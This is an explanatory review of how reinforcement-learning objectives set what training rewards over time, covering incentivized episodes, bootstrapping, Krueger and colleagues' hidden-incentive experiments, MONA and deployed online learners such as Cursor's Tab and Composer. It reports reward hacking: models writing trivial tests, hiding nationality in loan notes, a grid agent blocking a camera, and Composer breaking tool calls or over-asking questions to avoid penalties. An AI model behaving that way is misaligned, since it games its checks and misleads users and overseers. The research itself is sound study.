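Centering made the algorithms insensitive to constants added to the rewards. A very high γ still hurt performance on these larger tasks, but much less than without centering. This qualifies the results from the small tasks and supports treating γ as a parameter to tune.

In five of the tasks, nothing returned the robot to its starting position. When Wan and colleagues added random resets, with a probability of at most 1 per cent per step, SAC's gain over random behaviour became almost 15 times as large for the swimmer and three times as large for a humanoid learning to stand up. The humanoid had been getting stuck in poor positions. The swimmer had been turning its front segment further and further, to about −50 radians in the first million steps of one run, so its network kept receiving input values it had not received before. Converting each angle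 to its equivalent within a single turn raised SAC's gain more than elevenfold, although the physics was unchanged. Much of the difficulty therefore came from exploration and from how the network represented the state.

*Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (Farrahi and Mahmood, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with a continuing version of soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards an agent for varied behaviour. This version centers rewards and keeps γ below 1. As long as resets continued, it matched the episodic version and was less sensitive to γ. Farrahi and Mahmood also trained a simulated two-jointed arm to reach a series of targets, with ten runs of a million steps. Without a reset every 50 steps, most runs failed or learned much more slowly, because the arm stood still or stayed pressed against the limit of its joint. Making the agent's behaviour more random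 whenever its performance stalled recovered what was lost, both in simulation and on a real robot with a camera.

Adamczyk and colleagues removed the discount factor from SAC. They fix the level of the values by subtracting the network's output for one reference input, much as relative value iteration Q-learning does. On six simulated robots, with 20 runs each, their algorithm learned faster and finished with higher rewards than three earlier average-reward methods. Since none of these methods use discounting, the comparison provides little evidence about whether dropping it helps. The swimmer task provides some evidence, because ordinary SAC does poorly there with the customary γ of 0.99 and can solve the task only after γ is carefully tuned, while the average-reward algorithm has no γ to tune.

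*Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) traces a further problem with using neural networks in Differential Q-learning to the algorithm's update of R̄. In a table, an error of δ changes the corresponding entry by αδ, which keeps R̄ consistent with the values. In a network, the same error changes the weights, and the prediction may change by a different amount. For example, if the prediction is a weighted sum of features whose squares add up to 4, it changes by 4αδ. R̄ and the values then become inconsistent, and because R̄ is used to compute the next error, the mistake can build up.

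In the Atari game Breakout, this made the estimate of the average reward diverge. Rojas and Lee address this by measuring how much the network's predictions actually changed and updating R̄ in proportion. The estimate then stayed much more stable from each of three starting guesses, and the agent scored better early in training. They caution that deep average-reward methods may have other sources of instability.

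Discounting remains the standard choice in practice, and Shtossel and colleagues describe average reward as the less popular formulation. Most tests of undiscounted methods are still simulations or small research problems, though Shtossel and colleagues also tried a variant of R-learning on real Bitcoin trading data. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) used Differential Q-learning to train agents to meet requirements such as returning to a place again and again, forever. The agents learned to do this without resets, including in cases where earlier methods failed. Reward centering is easier to adopt, because a programmer can add it to an existing discounted algorithm with one extra estimate and a few changed lines of code.

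## What does training reward when there is no episode boundary?

An average-reward objective covers an endless future, but an agent learns from a finite number of updates. Each update uses only rewards the agent has already received, or estimates built from them. The objective and the consequences that can change the agent's weights may therefore cover very different stretches of time. Any claim about what training teaches an agent to care about depends on what changes the weights.

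### The episode on paper and the episode in the gradients

Carlsmith separates two meanings of "episode". The *intuitive episode* is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or a chatbot's conversation with a user, that a designer has chosen to call an episode and reward at its end. The *incentivized episode* is the span of time after an action over which training directly penalizes a model for failing to optimize. A consequence falls inside that span only if it can affect the gradients, the adjustments that training makes to the weights.

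If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode lasts at most six months, because nothing that happens later can affect an update. For an action on 1 June, the limit is one month. The incentivized episode can be much shorter than the training run. If every conversation starts afresh and each update uses only that conversation's reward, the incentivized episode is one conversation.

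A continuing task has no intuitive episode, but it still has an incentivized one. If the data-centre program learns for six months without a reset, its updates can respond to at most six months of actual results, whatever its objective. If it never stopped learning, there would be no final date to set a limit, but each update would still depend only on the past. (A model may come to care about later outcomes for other reasons, but then training has not directly penalized it for ignoring them.)

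A designer can lengthen the incentivized episode by accident. Carlsmith warns against editing the rewards of old episodes because doing so could give a model a reason to influence the edits. If developers revise a conversation's reward a month later and train on the new value, anything the model's answer caused during that month can affect the update.

A designer can test whether the incentivized episode matches what they call an episode by letting an agent give up reward in one episode for more reward in the next. In Carlsmith's example, the designer calls each day an episode, and each day the agent can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If training pushes the agent to give, the incentivized episode is longer than a day.

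After talking to several researchers, Carlsmith concluded that at least some algorithms, and perhaps training by default, don't favour giving, even though an agent that gives every day collects far more over the whole run. After a generous day, the agent gets 11 points for taking and 10 for giving. After a selfish day, it gets 1 point for taking and 0 for giving. An update that compares only the current day's rewards therefore favours taking by 1 point in both cases.

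Carlsmith was less sure what happens if the agent doesn't know which kind of day it is in and training reinforces any action that earns more than expected. Training would then reinforce whatever the agent did on a lucky day, including giving.

Suppose an agent trained with REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, gives with probability 0.2. For each point of reward, REINFORCE raises the parameter that controls this probability by 0.8 units if the agent gave and lowers it by 0.2 units if it took. The 10 inherited points arrive whichever action the agent chooses today, so their expected effect on the parameter is 10 × (0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2) = 0. The only other reward is the extra point for taking, so the expected update makes taking more likely.

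### Credit for rewards that nobody has observed

Many algorithms also train a *critic*, which estimates the value of each state. They credit an action with the rewards observed for some time after it, plus the critic's prediction of the rewards after that. This is a form of bootstrapping, and it can lead the agent to take into account rewards beyond the end of an episode.

Pardo and colleagues recommend it for tasks that have no natural time limit but that a designer cuts into short pieces for training. When the clock runs out, the algorithm adds the discounted value of the final state instead of treating the future as worth nothing:

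value of *s* = E[discounted rewards up to the cut-off + γ^(steps until the cut-off) × value of the state at the cut-off]

The Last Moment task shows how much bootstrapping at the time limit can matter. An agent gains 1 point for jumping into a trap and then loses 1 point on every later step. In a ten-step episode, the worst possible total is −8, from jumping immediately and losing a point on each of the other nine steps. But if γ = 0.99, a critic that bootstraps at the time limit learns a value for the trap that satisfies v = −1 + 0.99v, which gives v = −100. A jump on the last step gets a credit of 1 without bootstrapping and 1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −98 with it, so training with bootstrapping penalizes the jump for losses that would come only after the episode ended.

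Bootstrapping at the cut-off also works with neural networks. Pardo and colleagues used it to train the one-legged hopping robot that had learned to dive at the end of a fixed time limit. Trained in episodes of only 200 steps, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours.

In one of the paper's grid worlds, the agent gets 50 points for reaching one corner and 20 for reaching another, and every episode ends after at most three steps. The bootstrapping agent learned to head for the 50 points even from squares where it could not reach them in time. It learned that the squares near that corner were valuable from episodes that started there. When other episodes ended on those squares, bootstrapping passed their value back to squares further away. The agent therefore credited its actions with rewards that could not have followed them in any single episode, although it had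 received such rewards in other episodes.

Carlsmith's limit still holds in one sense, because what actually happens after training ends can't influence training. Suppose the trap actually opens after 50 steps and gives the agent a large prize. If every episode starts outside the trap and lasts ten steps, the prize can't affect training, and the updates continue to punish the jump. But training can punish an agent for ignoring *predicted* outcomes, however distant they are.

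The recalibration example is an extreme case, because the gain from recalibrating the data centre's equipment takes about 101,000 minutes to make up for the points lost. If training lasts 10,000 minutes, a program that recalibrates at the start loses 910 points overall. An average-reward critic with accurate values would still assign a higher value to recalibrating, because the program can measure the initial loss and the gain of 0.01 points a minute long before the gain makes up for the loss. In practice, noise could easily hide such a small gain. Pardo and colleagues stress that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions, which in turn require enough exploration.

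Carlsmith discusses a similar case in which a human supervisor forecasts how many gold coins an action will eventually produce and immediately rewards the action based on that forecast. If the forecasts were perfect, the gradients would be the same as if the supervisor had waited for the coins before giving the reward. Carlsmith still leaves predicted consequences outside the incentivized episode, which covers only ordinary causal influence. But he notes that designers could use such predictions to train a long-horizon optimizer with short episodes.

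Extending this point from a human forecaster to a learned critic is an inference, but the gradients don't depend on who makes the forecast. An average-reward learner would then have an incentivized episode no longer than its training, while its updates could reward foresight without any fixed limit. A short training run is therefore weak evidence that an agent learned to consider only the short term. (Credit also differs from action to action within an episode, which is why Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes seeking return on the current action from seeking reward on the whole episode.)

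### A game against one's past self

REINFORCE with γ = 0 has no critic and gives later rewards no weight, so it should ignore the future. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether this and other supposedly short-sighted methods actually ignore the future. They were concerned about learners that improve their scores by changing their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender can predict clicks better by modelling its users more accurately or by making them more predictable. They call an incentive *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and *revealed* if the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and training.

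Their test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the immediate reward by half a point and raises the reward at the next step by 1 point. An agent with a discount factor γ above 0.5 should cooperate, because the discounted gain, γ × 1, is then larger than the immediate loss. An average-reward agent should too, because always cooperating earns 0 per step and always defecting earns −0.5.

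Krueger and colleagues set γ to 0, which in effect makes each step its own episode. The agent cannot see its previous action, and its policy is a single number that determines how often it defects. With γ = 0, it should learn to defect. A method fails their test if its agents cooperate more often than they defect.

REINFORCE passed, and its agents almost always defected. The cancellation in the previous example explains this. The point from past cooperation arrives whichever action the agent chooses now, so on average it doesn't favour either action.

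The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many agents side by side. After every interval of *T* steps, the algorithm replaces the worst-performing 20 per cent with copies of the best-performing 20 per cent, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each agent still learned by REINFORCE with γ = 0, and selection used only the reward on the last step of the interval. Yet large populations often learned to cooperate, especially when the intervals were short.

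A companion test produced the same pattern in supervised learning, where a program learns to predict given answers. The program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Programs trained with ordinary gradient descent guessed close to zero. Programs trained with population-based training and a large population often made a worse guess at one step, which let them predict better at the next.

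Carlsmith gives a simpler example of how selection can act across episodes. Suppose a thousand agents each play a hundred games of StarCraft, and the designer keeps the one that does best in the last game. If an agent can sacrifice an early game to do better in the last one, selection favours doing so, even if every update within a game depends only on that game.

### Two routes to cooperation

Krueger and colleagues propose two mechanisms and isolate each with a separate experiment.

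One possible explanation is that selection optimizes over a longer period than the updates do. An experiment tested this by replacing population-based selection with a second layer of REINFORCE, which adjusted the agents to maximize their total reward over the last *T* steps. Agents learned to cooperate when *T* was more than 1, but not when it was 1.

Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even with *T* = 1, when selection is based on a single step. The other proposed mechanism is a correlation between an agent's policy and the situation its earlier actions created. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago, so its current reward tends to be higher.

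Krueger and colleagues trace this through a population of five agents that all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting and earns 0.5, so the algorithm copies it over another agent. At the next step, the copy earns 0.5, because it benefits from the cooperation of the agent it replaced, while the original defector earns −0.5. The algorithm therefore replaces the original with the copy, which changes nothing because both defect. Defection fails to spread. (The paper describes this as a repeating cycle. By its own reward table, both defectors would earn −0.5 at the following step, and the algorithm would start replacing them with cooperators.)

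The researchers used ordinary Q-learning with γ = 0 and no selection to isolate the correlation. Each action's estimated value is then the average of all the rewards the agent has received for it. The agent usually takes the action with the higher average, but one time in ten it picks at random, so it takes the lower-valued action about 5 per cent of the time.

If the agent had cooperated and defected equally often beforehand, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5, and it would learn to defect. But its past actions depend on its past policy. For example, suppose it has spent one long period mostly defecting and another, equally long, mostly cooperating:

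| Data | Average reward for defecting | Average reward for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Period of mostly defecting | −0.45 | −0.95 |
| Period of mostly cooperating | 0.45 | −0.05 |
| Both periods together | −0.405 | −0.095 |

Defecting is better by half a point within each period, but cooperating looks better when the agent combines the periods, because most of its defections happened in the bad period and most of its cooperation in the good one. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. REINFORCE avoids it because each update uses only the current action and reward, rather than an average over old policies.

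The same calculation may explain why an agent can keep cooperating most of the time but not always. While the agent cooperates, its occasional defections earn 0.5 and raise the average for defecting. Once that average exceeds the average for cooperating, the agent starts to defect. It gains 0.5 once and then loses 0.5 a step, which pulls the average for defecting back down. In the runs with persistent cooperation, the two averages stayed close together, both around −0.07.

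In three of the first five runs the paper shows, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Across all 30 runs, 10 agents mostly cooperated and the others learned to defect. The pattern persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, although they did not prove that it would last forever.

The result also depended on the agents' starting point. Krueger and colleagues gave each agent an artificial memory of defecting twice in a row and losing 0.5, and set its initial state as if it had just cooperated. Without this setup, every agent learned to defect. The experiment therefore shows that Q-learning with γ = 0 *can* favour later rewards, but gives little reason to expect this from an ordinary start.

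### A recommender that changes its audience

To test whether the same thing could happen in a more realistic task, the researchers simulated a news recommender with ten types of users and ten types of articles. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender puts an article at the top of the page, and the user clicks on something. Seeing an article always makes that type of user more interested in similar ones, and users who like what they see become more likely to return. The recommender is a small neural network that is trained only to predict the next click.

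Krueger and colleagues ran this simulation 20 times with population-based training and 20 times without, using 20 recommenders in each run. Every ten steps, population-based training kept the recommenders with the most accurate predictions. Recommenders trained this way became accurate sooner, but their users changed faster, and users' interests moved further from where they had started. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience.

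The audience also changed without selection, because the researchers built the simulation so that recommendations influence users. Selection increased the change only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60 per cent. Below that level, recommenders with selection changed their users less than those without it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit this incentive. They describe the simulation as extremely crude, and the main results held only if the mix of users changed faster than the users' interests did.

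Accuracy was the measure of success in both sets of runs, and no one told the recommenders to change their users. The sets differed only in how training used the accuracy measure.

### Moving learners between environments

The researchers also tried a remedy called *context swapping*, which runs several learners in separate copies of an environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. An agent that cooperates loses half a point, but the benefit goes to the next agent to occupy that copy, so cooperation helps a competitor in the selection process. For this to work, there must be more copies than steps between selections, so that no agent can return to a copy in time to benefit from its own cooperation.

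In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to the level seen without selection. It also stopped Q-learning from settling on cooperation in any run. The main exception was a population of ten agents with selection after every step, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

In the news simulation with population-based training, context swapping had no significant effect on how much the audience changed. Without population-based training, it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues believe the method doesn't suit this task because each copy's audience develops differently, so the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another.

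That is a serious limitation for continuing tasks, where an agent's past actions can keep shaping its environment for a long time. A company with one data centre can't rotate its controller among identical data centres. The method also assumes separate learners. If many copies of one network act in parallel and share all their updates, the next agent in each environment has the same policy as the last one. A learner that pools all its data, as the Q-learning agent does, could still find the misleading correlation.

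### From toy agents to language models

The agents in the game do not represent the future. Each agent's policy is a single number, and the agents that cooperate do so because of how an algorithm selected them or averaged their rewards. The experiments therefore show what learning methods reinforce and provide no evidence about goals or plans. They also show that setting γ to 0 does not always confine training to immediate rewards. A developer who adds a selection step can change the effective horizon without changing the reward function.

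It is less clear how strongly this applies to large systems. Developers also select among models, for example by keeping the best of several training runs. But cooperation in the game was most common with large populations and frequent selection, and a developer who chooses once among a few finished models applies far less selection pressure. Carlsmith expects that researchers' choices among algorithms usually have too weak an effect, compared with gradient descent, to matter much for the probability of scheming.

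Results from the same game would be hard to interpret for a pretrained language model, because it was trained on many descriptions of the prisoner's dilemma and might cooperate by imitation. The more informative experiments with language models vary which later rewards count toward an action during training.

In this kind of training, an episode usually ends when the response does. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains that the model ends the episode by producing a marker that closes its response, after which the reward can follow. The model's policy therefore determines how long its episodes last. Treating each token (a word or part of a word) as a separate episode would be misleading even in pretraining, where the model predicts one token at a time. Carlsmith points out that training also encourages a transformer, the standard type of language model, to do computation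 that helps it predict later tokens.

Some developers deliberately extend credit across several episodes. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) give a model up to three attempts at the same task. After each failure, the model writes a reflection on what went wrong and starts again from the same initial state. The researchers call each attempt an episode, but the incentivized episode is the whole series, because the return for an action includes rewards from later attempts. Those rewards are multiplied by 0.6 for each move from one attempt to the next, so if the first attempt fails and the second succeeds, the actions in the first get credit for about 60 per cent of the later reward.

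Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same number of attempts, this training raised success rates by 11 percentage points on the puzzle game Sokoban, 14 on Minesweeper and 19 on a simulated shopping site. In Minesweeper, the model also tried a wider variety of moves. The experiment used a base model with only about 4 billion parameters and series of at most three attempts, but it shows that language models can learn to use one episode to prepare for the next when the updates reward it.

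*MAGE* (2026) goes further by rewarding each attempt for its *improvement* on the previous one. With two attempts, a cross-episode discount factor of γ and no discounting within an attempt, the credit at the start of the first attempt is

first score + γ × (second score − first score) = (1 − γ) × first score + γ × second score

As γ approaches 1, the first score stops mattering, so an agent would have no reason to do well on its first attempt except to learn something for the second. A designer who treated each attempt as a separate episode would misjudge what this training rewards.

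Removing credit across episodes doesn't always remove the behaviour that credit was meant to encourage. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration* (2025), agents face the same problem repeatedly, such as a choice among three slot machines with unknown payouts. With the cross-episode discount factor set to 0, the agents still explored and performed about as well as before. So exploration alone doesn't show that training gave an agent credit for later episodes.

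In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence that a shorter optimization horizon can change a language model's behaviour. They trained versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. In one task, the model writes tests for a piece of code and is rewarded if they are correct, then writes the code and is rewarded if it passes those tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives the first step credit for the second step's reward, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, for example by making the right output the same in every test. It then wrote poor code that passed them.

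MONA removes that credit by optimizing each step only for its own reward, which can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. Across ten runs with each method, models trained with MONA scored lower on their own tests than ordinarily trained models but higher on high-quality held-out tests. The researchers also found that ordinary training led to multi-step cheating in two other tasks, and that MONA prevented it. A model reviewing loan applications learned to hide information about nationality in its notes, and a simple agent in a grid world learned to block a camera so that it could score twice.

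Like a critic, the overseer's judgement gives an action credit for consequences that haven't happened yet. But a critic learns from the rewards that actually follow, so if trivial tests lead to high scores, it would learn to predict those scores and pass credit back to the step that wrote the tests. An overseer who expects trivial tests to be useless wouldn't give that step credit. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require that the judgement not depend on the observed results of the agent's action, and they show that multi-step cheating can return if it does.

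Their method removes the incentive that reinforcement learning creates to pursue long-term strategies, but they don't claim that short-sighted updates guarantee short-sighted behaviour. A model may still pursue a long-term strategy for some other reason, such as a "character" acquired elsewhere in training. The method also can't stop a model from cheating within one step, and it may reduce performance because the model no longer learns good strategies that the overseer fails to recognize. For the data-centre program, the decision to recalibrate would depend on whether an overseer believed a forecast that the benefits would make up for the work in ten weeks.

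## Do systems that learn in deployment already use unbounded objectives?

The best-documented systems that learn in deployment do not use unbounded objectives. They assign credit over spans ranging from a single code suggestion to a few hours of a driver's earnings. One company models its task as endless but discounts later rewards. A system's update interval is a poor guide to its horizon. The system that updates every few seconds optimizes over hours, while one that updates every two hours optimizes only the next suggestion.

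### Cursor Tab

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI models. Its Tab model, which predicts a programmer's next edit, runs whenever the programmer types a character or moves the cursor. In September 2025 it handled over 400 million requests a day, or about 25 to 33 million in each update cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if the programmer rejects it. Showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability *p*, showing it has an expected reward of

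0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

A model that maximizes this reward shows a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent.

The actual reward also accounts for the suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to make more suggestions. Credit may therefore cover a short run of linked suggestions, although Jackson and colleagues don't give the formula. In the single-step objective that Behdin and colleagues attribute to Tab, the situations come from a fixed distribution and the model affects only the reward in each one, so a suggestion gets no credit for making tomorrow's code easier to predict.

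The trained model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. For the same number of requests, the number of accepted suggestions would have barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all of the reduction would have been in suggestions that programmers rejected.

Cursor updates Tab frequently because its algorithm is a policy gradient method like REINFORCE, whose formula is correct only for actions sampled from the current policy. After each update, Cursor has to deploy the new model to users to get valid data. Training only on data from the current policy should also help keep the horizon short, since Q-learning sometimes favoured later rewards in Krueger and colleagues' game because it averaged data from old policies.

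### Composer's live training

Composer is Cursor's model for larger jobs. It reads files, runs commands and edits code at a user's request. Cursor trains it mainly in simulated coding environments, but also on real use, because users are much harder to simulate than computers. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the training on real use.

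In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, turns users' responses into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights. It then runs the new version through a set of tests and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The whole process takes about five hours, so Composer can change several times a day. (The tests are a form of selection, but they only accept or reject one candidate. The selection that produced cooperation in Krueger and colleagues' game repeatedly chose among many competing agents.)

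Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up message | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues don't disclose the full reward formula, whether they discount later rewards, or whether an early response in a conversation gets credit for what the user does several messages later. The five-hour cycle suggests a rough limit on how late a consequence can appear and still count. Almost all the data in an update comes from the version then in use, so a consequence that appears days later would usually be missed. A critic that predicted later consequences could extend credit beyond that limit.

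### Two ways to avoid a penalty

A short horizon did not stop Composer from exploiting its reward. Cursor originally discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so avoided negative rewards. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

Discarded examples can't reinforce anything, so this behaviour probably spread through the penalties for failed attempts. Each penalty lowers the probability of similar attempts, which raises the probability of everything else the model could do, including breaking the call.

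In the other exploit, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never penalized asking too many questions. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

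Tab's reward is similar in that showing nothing earns 0. This is useful for Tab because a programmer who sees no suggestion keeps typing, but someone who has asked Composer for a change still needs it.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but also harder to get away with, because real users object when the model doesn't help them. They compare each attempt to a bug report. Their argument holds only as far as the reward captures what users want. The reward failed to do this in the case of the clarifying questions, and Cursor found the problem through monitoring. Both exploits earned their reward within a single interaction, so limiting credit for later interactions would not have prevented them.

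### Longer tasks

Jackson and colleagues expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a finished result rather than a single edit. They are adapting the live training to this. If one judgement covers six hours of work, the horizon is at least six hours, and by the time the judgement arrives, Cursor may have replaced the model that started the job. The update would then use data from an old policy, which they say makes training harder.

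Composer's simulated training already assigns credit across long tasks. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that when an attempt grows longer than the model can read at once, the model summarizes its progress and continues from the summary. The final reward applies to every token in the chain, including the summaries, so training reinforces a summary that preserved the right details even if the result came much later. Early and late tokens in a task get the same credit, as they would under an undiscounted episodic return, but nothing carries over to the next task.

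The reward also includes a penalty for length, which grows more and more slowly as the model uses more tokens, tool calls and turns. For an amount of effort *x*, the penalty is

((1 + *kx*)^(1−*q*) − 1) / (*k*(1 − *q*))

where *k* and *q* are constants that set the curve. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 1/2, the first 3 units of effort cost 2 points, the next 5 cost another 2, and the next 7 another 2. An average-reward agent would subtract the same amount for every step. Cursor's curve makes the model quick on easy requests without discouraging long work on hard ones.

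By May 2026, attempts could run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a single final reward gave little information about which decisions had helped or hurt, since one bad tool call among hundreds barely affects the result. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to add feedback where the mistake happened. The trainers insert a short hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and see how it changes the model's probabilities. They then train the model to produce those probabilities without the hint. They also keep the reward for the whole attempt, so the method assigns credit more precisely within a task but doesn't change where the task ends.

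### Lyft's matching system

Lyft's ride-matching system faces a continuing task but uses a discounted objective. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, define the value of a state as a driver's expected long-term discounted earnings from that time and place. They treat each driver as a separate agent because a single agent for a whole city would have too many possible combinations of matches to consider.

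In their example, two drivers start in Oakland at 7 am. One earns $300 before logging off, and the other takes fewer trips or stops early and earns $150. The value of being in Oakland at 7 am is the average, $225. Azagirre and colleagues describe this value as covering "the subsequent hours".

The system updates a driver's value with

V(s) ← V(s) + α × [r + γᵈ × V(s′) − V(s)]

where *r* is the fare, *d* is the length of the trip, s′ is the destination and α is the step size. Suppose a driver in Oakland takes a $45 ride to San Francisco, and the discounted value of arriving there is $190. The error is 45 + 190 − 225 = 10. With α = 0.1, the value of Oakland at 7 am rises from $225 to $226. An idle driver makes a four-second "trip" with no fare, which normally lowers the value slightly.

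Every few seconds, the system gathers the waiting riders and available drivers and picks the set of matches with the highest total worth. Ignoring cancellations, a match's worth is the same error term. The $45 San Francisco ride is worth $10 to the driver. A $30 ride to a place with a discounted value of $215 would be worth $20 because it leaves the driver better placed, so the system would prefer it.

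The system treats the destination as certain and can learn from a match before the trip is over. Because it uses bootstrapping, it can estimate values over hours from data on single trips.

Azagirre and colleagues don't give the discount factor, but a horizon of a few hours would suit the problem. When Lyft switched between its old and new methods in experiments, most measures took two to three hours to settle, which is an informal indication of how long the effects of a matching policy last in a city. A three-hour horizon would contain 2,700 four-second steps, corresponding to a γ of about 0.9996 per step. A dollar earned a day later would then count for about 0.03 cents.

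In those experiments, the share of requests for which Lyft could not find a driver fell by 13 per cent, and rider cancellations fell by 3 per cent. In 2021, Lyft introduced the system everywhere it operated and estimated the extra revenue at over $30 million a year. Azagirre and colleagues call it the first documented ride-matching algorithm that learns in real time, although *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (2022) makes a similar claim for another dispatching system.

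### Uber's endless formulation

Uber's formulation comes closer to an unbounded objective. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* models the task with an infinite horizon and uses a neural network to estimate drivers' values. It describes the discount factor as a "numerical trick" that keeps those values finite. Uber uses the network in more than 400 cities and retrains it every week, whereas Lyft's updates are continuous. In experiments, Uber's system raised drivers' earnings by 0.52 per cent and reduced cancellations by riders by 2.2 per cent.

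The discount keeps the total reward finite and also penalizes waiting. Uber gives zero reward for time without a passenger. In an endless task with a plain sum of rewards, an hour's wait for the next fare wouldn't lower a driver's total, because the same fares would still follow. Discounting reduces the value of every fare after the wait. An average-reward method would instead subtract what the driver usually earns in that time. For a driver who averages $30 an hour, a 20-minute wait would cost $10.

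Uber next aims to handle delayed feedback better, since the effects of a match often appear hours later. Even then, the practical horizon would be hours, although the formula sets no time limit.

### What the frontier laboratories do

Most developers of large language models fix a model's weights before release. Jackson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most providers other than Cursor trained on static datasets or paid people to label data, and released new models to users only as named versions every few months. Behdin and colleagues call this pattern "train-then-fix" and say that most deployed reinforcement learning follows it.

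Named releases now come much faster. *Last Week in AI #345* (Last Week in AI, 2026) lists four launches by Anthropic and OpenAI in September 2026. News of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol appeared a week after news of GPT-6 Sol. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November. A company can pause releases this way only if each release is a separate decision rather than part of a continuous stream of updates.

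A release schedule is still incomplete evidence. It doesn't show whether feedback on one model helps train the next, or whether a developer adjusts a model's weights without changing its name. A change in behaviour also doesn't prove that the weights have changed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, passes cybersecurity requests to an older, weaker model, and changing such a rule would alter the answers users get without any training.

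Google Research's *The sleep framework* presents a research method for helping language models retain knowledge as they continue to learn. Its publication is not evidence that Google updates its released Gemini models this way.

Grok, the model family from Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, may be an exception. Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a post on a vendor's blog, says Grok 4.20 improves every week from real-world use. The post doesn't establish what changes each week, what is rewarded or how far into the future rewards count. Small conventional releases based on users' complaints would also fit the description.

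SpaceXAI has also gained Cursor's experience with live training. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that the company had acquired Cursor and trained Grok 4.5 alongside it. In December, Smith (2026) reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting* that the product had taken the Grok name. A frontier developer now owns the best-documented method for retraining a language model on its users' responses several times a day, though this doesn't establish whether it applies that method to Grok's own weights.

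### Memory kept as text

An assistant can adapt to its users without changing its weights. Suppose a coding assistant writes "this project uses tabs, not spaces" in a file and reads that file at the start of every session. Its behaviour changes at once, but only in that project, and deleting the line reverses the change. This kind of adaptation involves no reward and changes no value function. An update to Tab's weights, by contrast, affects every user, and Cursor could not undo it by deleting a single line.

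Text memory can nevertheless extend an agent's influence over time. A note an assistant writes today may shape what it does next year, even if training rewarded it only for separate hour-long tasks. But this memory adds no penalty for ignoring the distant future.

Training could add such a penalty. Composer's summaries are a small example, because the final reward reinforces summaries that helped later in the same task. If a developer trained an assistant on a year of linked sessions and gave its early notes credit for later results, the training objective would have a one-year horizon. Once training stopped, the assistant would keep the note-taking habits it had learned, but new notes would not change its weights.

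Behdin and colleagues observe that a model's context, the text it is currently reading, can in principle serve as a learner's changing internal state, so a model with fixed weights could count as a continual learner. They leave open whether a context of limited length can support the exploration and credit assignment that learning from rewards requires.

### The systems compared

| System | What changes | Update interval | What earns reward | How far ahead credit reaches |
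|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | Network weights | 1.5 to 2 hours | Suggestions that programmers accept | One suggestion, possibly with linked ones |
| Composer, live training | Network weights | As little as 5 hours | Users' responses, by an undisclosed formula | Feedback usually within an hour; discounting and credit across messages undisclosed |
| Composer 2 and 2.5, simulated training | Network weights before release | Each training step | Quality of the finished work, less a penalty for length | The end of one task |
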